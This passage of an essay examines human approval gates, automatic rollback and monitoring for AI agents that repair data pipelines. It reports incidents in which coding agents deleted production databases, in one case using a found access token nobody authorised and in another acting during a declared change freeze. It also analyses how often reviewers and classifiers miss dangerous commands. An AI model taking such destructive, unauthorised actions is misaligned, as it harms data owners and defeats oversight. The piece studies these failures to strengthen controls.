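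If the engineer doesn't answer, the harness must not treat silence as approval. The citywide trip count doesn't depend on the join, so the report can go out with that figure and a note that the district totals are late. An owner has to choose this fallback in advance, because nobody will be available to ask at 3 a.m.

The rule causes more trouble if dispatchers use the district totals at 5 a.m. to position taxis. Last week's totals, clearly labelled, may be good enough for them. If those totals aren't good enough, the harness should wake the engineer. If another program reads the report, a label won't help unless that program is written to reject old data.

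Had the step run out of memory instead, the harness would have raised the limit and let everyone sleep.

### An approval gate and an automatic undo

Two designs from 2026 put the human decision in different places. In the August design, Eshun and colleagues use the example of a renamed column. A supplier changes "customer_id" to "cust_id", and a check on the table's structure fails before the data enters the pipeline. One agent finds that the change puts 14 downstream tables and two dashboards at risk. Another compares the structure with the last successful run and finds a similar incident from four months earlier. A third selects a prewritten repair procedure, which submits a code change for one engineer to approve. Once the engineer approves it, the harness merges the change and reloads the affected data, and a final agent reruns the failed check.

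The gate depends on the type of action, so it applies however confident the diagnosis is. But if the agent had picked a billing ID of the same type and the engineer had approved it, that last check could still have passed.

The design also records whether a person or only the software confirmed each repair, so that a lucky recovery counts for less in later diagnoses. Once a repair has worked several times, the team can turn it into a fixed rule. The proposal includes a small working program but no data on how often the agents make correct repairs or the engineers catch mistakes.

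The second design has no approval step. In Seifert (2026), in *My pipeline inspector got hands*, a data engineer describes an agent for jobs that load data into the Snowflake platform. An earlier version only read the logs and posted a diagnosis for the morning. Since November, it has been able to act:

1. A failed job starts the agent, which reads the log, nearby runs and the source code.
2. It assigns the failure to a class, such as "transient", "code", "config" or "upstream_data".
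3. For a transient failure, it can retry the job once. For a code or configuration fault, it can submit exact text edits with a one-sentence reason.
4. Ordinary code applies the edits to the main version of the pipeline, deploys it and runs the job again.
5. If that run fails, the code undoes the edits.

The code blocks repairs to a run it has already tried to repair, a run that a repair started, or a job with three attempts in the past 24 hours. It also requires "high" confidence, but the agent rates its own confidence. Every attempt goes into a log table, and a kill switch can disable each type of action. If the switch's entry is missing, the code treats the action as enabled, so disabling actions by default would be safer, because losing the entries would otherwise leave the agent active.

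The undo step works well when a repair fails with an error, but a repair that finishes with the wrong output never triggers it. The model's classification of the fault also determines whether a person gets involved. If the model labels a renamed column "upstream_data", the agent takes no action, but if it labels the same fault "code", the agent can edit the join and deploy the change.

Seifert checked the agent's diagnoses for a period before giving it write access, which is a sensible order. This is evidence that one engineer can build and trust such a system, but it doesn't show how often the repairs are right. The log table could help measure that, but somebody would also have to examine the outputs of the attempts marked "succeeded", because that status means only that the rerun finished.

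Companies give their agents different amounts of freedom. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a Microsoft database troubleshooter that runs only read-only queries and draws on knowledge that engineers can correct. *Stories from the Factory Floor*, by the software company LaunchDarkly, describes three agents that take an alert as far as a proposed code change without routine human involvement. Paradime, which sells a data-pipeline service, lets an engineer either press a button to get a proposed fix or add two lines to a schedule to make repairs automatic. This makes it very easy to remove the person, and the two lines are the same whether the pipeline has thorough checks or none.

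### Repairs that destroyed data

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had encountered mismatched credentials in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

The cloud provider, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it had treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect at once.

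OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The backups had seemed lost because the deletion also hid them. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than the first reports suggested, but the recovery depended on the provider, not on any control PocketOS had over its agent.

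An approval prompt might not have prevented this. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with no reference to production. A person who saw only that text would have had to look up the volume to recognise the danger.

People make the same mistake without an agent. Earlier that month, another Railway customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one to fix the conflict, and it was the one with the production data, according to the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Railway now also delays those deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers from their own mistakes as well as an agent's.

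Telling an agent not to change anything is weaker protection than blocking its write access. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent could still write to the live database during the freeze.

Such accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, since superseded, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. These incidents show which permissions made the damage possible, but not how often repairs destroy data, because they became news for being dramatic.

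### How carefully people approve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why machines are hard to supervise. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to mean watching for rare problems and taking over when the automatic system fails. People are poorly suited to both, because they can't concentrate for long on a display where little happens and their skills fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

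A repair agent creates the same conditions. If it handles the routine crashes, engineers see only the difficult ones, and have less recent experience of the pipeline each time. They can keep some of that experience by repairing a few failures themselves, including faults that a colleague introduces for practice.

Recent figures from coding agents suggest that approving requests becomes a habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. That share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber.

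A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

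Anthropic's automatic classifier, the product the company was promoting, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, so engineers might be more careful with their company's data. But the commands were meant to be obvious, and many bad repairs are harder to spot. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

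The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Joining trips on the wrong column is none of these. Anthropic's results are a good reason to let software screen commands for danger, a task that requires constant attention, but they don't show who should choose a join key. The engineer's advantage in that choice is knowing things the agent can't find out, such as what the supplier said on the phone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

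### What people catch, and how late

People find errors that automated checks miss. In the personal assistant described earlier, a person reading the output as an ordinary user caught about 70% of the silent failures. The study left out failures that the tests caught and those that nobody noticed, so 70% isn't the share of all failures that people catch.

Failures also went unnoticed for a long time. The longest in the original study went undetected for 60 days, and a later one for about five months. In that case, two jobs had been discarding the text they were meant to save and storing 327 useless notes instead. The operator discovered this only when an unrelated query returned a count of zero.

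Wu made the reading a weekly habit: 30 minutes, with no programming allowed, to look at the alerts, the delays, the amount of information and the quality of the answers. Suppose each weekly review has a chance $h$ of catching a continuing error that started at a random time. The average delay in days is

$$7\left(\frac{1}{h} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With weekly reviews, a perfect reviewer takes 3.5 days on average to catch an error, and one who catches half of the errors at each review takes 10.5 days. A nightly pipeline would publish about ten wrong reports in those 10.5 days. The delay is longer if the reviewer misses the same error every week.

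*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up from October, describes the same team's attempt to automate the reading. Each day, five fixed rules check for signs of past failures, such as an error code in a news digest. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text, and the code discards any failure the model reports without quoting its evidence word for word.

The rules detected all six known failures in the test and raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but they detected none of four failures that the team had held back as new. When the observer went live, it raised no alarms in 12 days, and Wu reports its accuracy as undefined because there was nothing to count. The observer itself also had ten silent failures. In one, the setting meant to enforce its verdicts would have done nothing, because the program never loaded the file that contained it.

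In 16 of the 24 incidents that the team labelled, the failure left no trace in the content for such a program to read, often because a job had never run. A person can notice that yesterday's digest didn't arrive, but a program that reads digests has nothing to examine. Checking what arrived against a list of expected outputs and arrival times would catch many of these cases without any judgment.

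When failures are visible in the text, the results support dividing the work between code and people. Code can check for known errors every day, which would cut the delay in finding them from weeks to at most a day, and people can spend their reviews looking for new ones. In August, for example, the operator noticed that a nightly summary had invented a credibility label for its sources. By that evening the team had written a sixth rule, which found that error and a similar one in the same text.

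### Fewer approvals with better evidence

The case against human gates is strong. Reviewers get tired, delay good repairs, and make mistakes. When a summary took nearly all its sources from a single month, Wu's team at first mistakenly concluded that the design was working as intended. A poor gate can also do harm because everyone assumes that somebody has checked the repair.

One option is to ask people less often, and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans, though some rejections surely reflect taste, and nobody has shown that users catch more errors in plans. A pipeline owner could have the agent ask for one decision about how to handle a renamed column, instead of separate permission to open the file, edit the code and rerun the step.

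Reviewers also decide better when they can see what changed. If an agent reads the price file as Latin-1, it can truthfully report that the file now loads without errors. A report that code compiles from the tables is more useful:

| | Last accepted run | Proposed repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encoding | UTF-8 | Latin-1 |
| Rows | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missing prices | 0 | 100 |
| Total | €23,000 | €18,000 |

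A person can ask why 100 prices are missing without knowing how Latin-1 works. Comparing a run with the last accepted one helps less when the data has really changed, as on the night of a storm, or when the last accepted run was also wrong. So the report should also list what the checks did not test.

Eshun and colleagues recommend that people take turns reviewing a sample of the repairs that go ahead without approval, because people start approving repairs without checking them when the agent is usually right. If 5% of repairs are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who recognises only half of the bad ones needs a sample of 119 for the same chance of finding one. The sample should be random because engineers who choose their own tend to pick repairs that already look odd.

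Such reviews can also show when a gate is no longer needed. But a long record of quick approvals is weak evidence that an agent is ready to work alone, because the reviewer may have missed bad repairs. Suppose an engineer has approved 60 encoding repairs and found nothing wrong. If the engineer would have recognised every bad repair, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad ones is about 5%. If the engineer catches only about 14% of them, as testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the bound rises to about 36%.

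The people who built the agent usually want it to succeed, which can affect how they read such a record. Wu dealt with this by writing down the conditions for activating the observer before looking at its trial results. A pipeline owner can do the same before removing a gate by writing down how many repairs to examine, how thoroughly to examine them, and how many errors would keep the gate in place. The owner should then test the remaining gate with a planted bad repair, in case it, like the observer's switch, isn't connected to anything.
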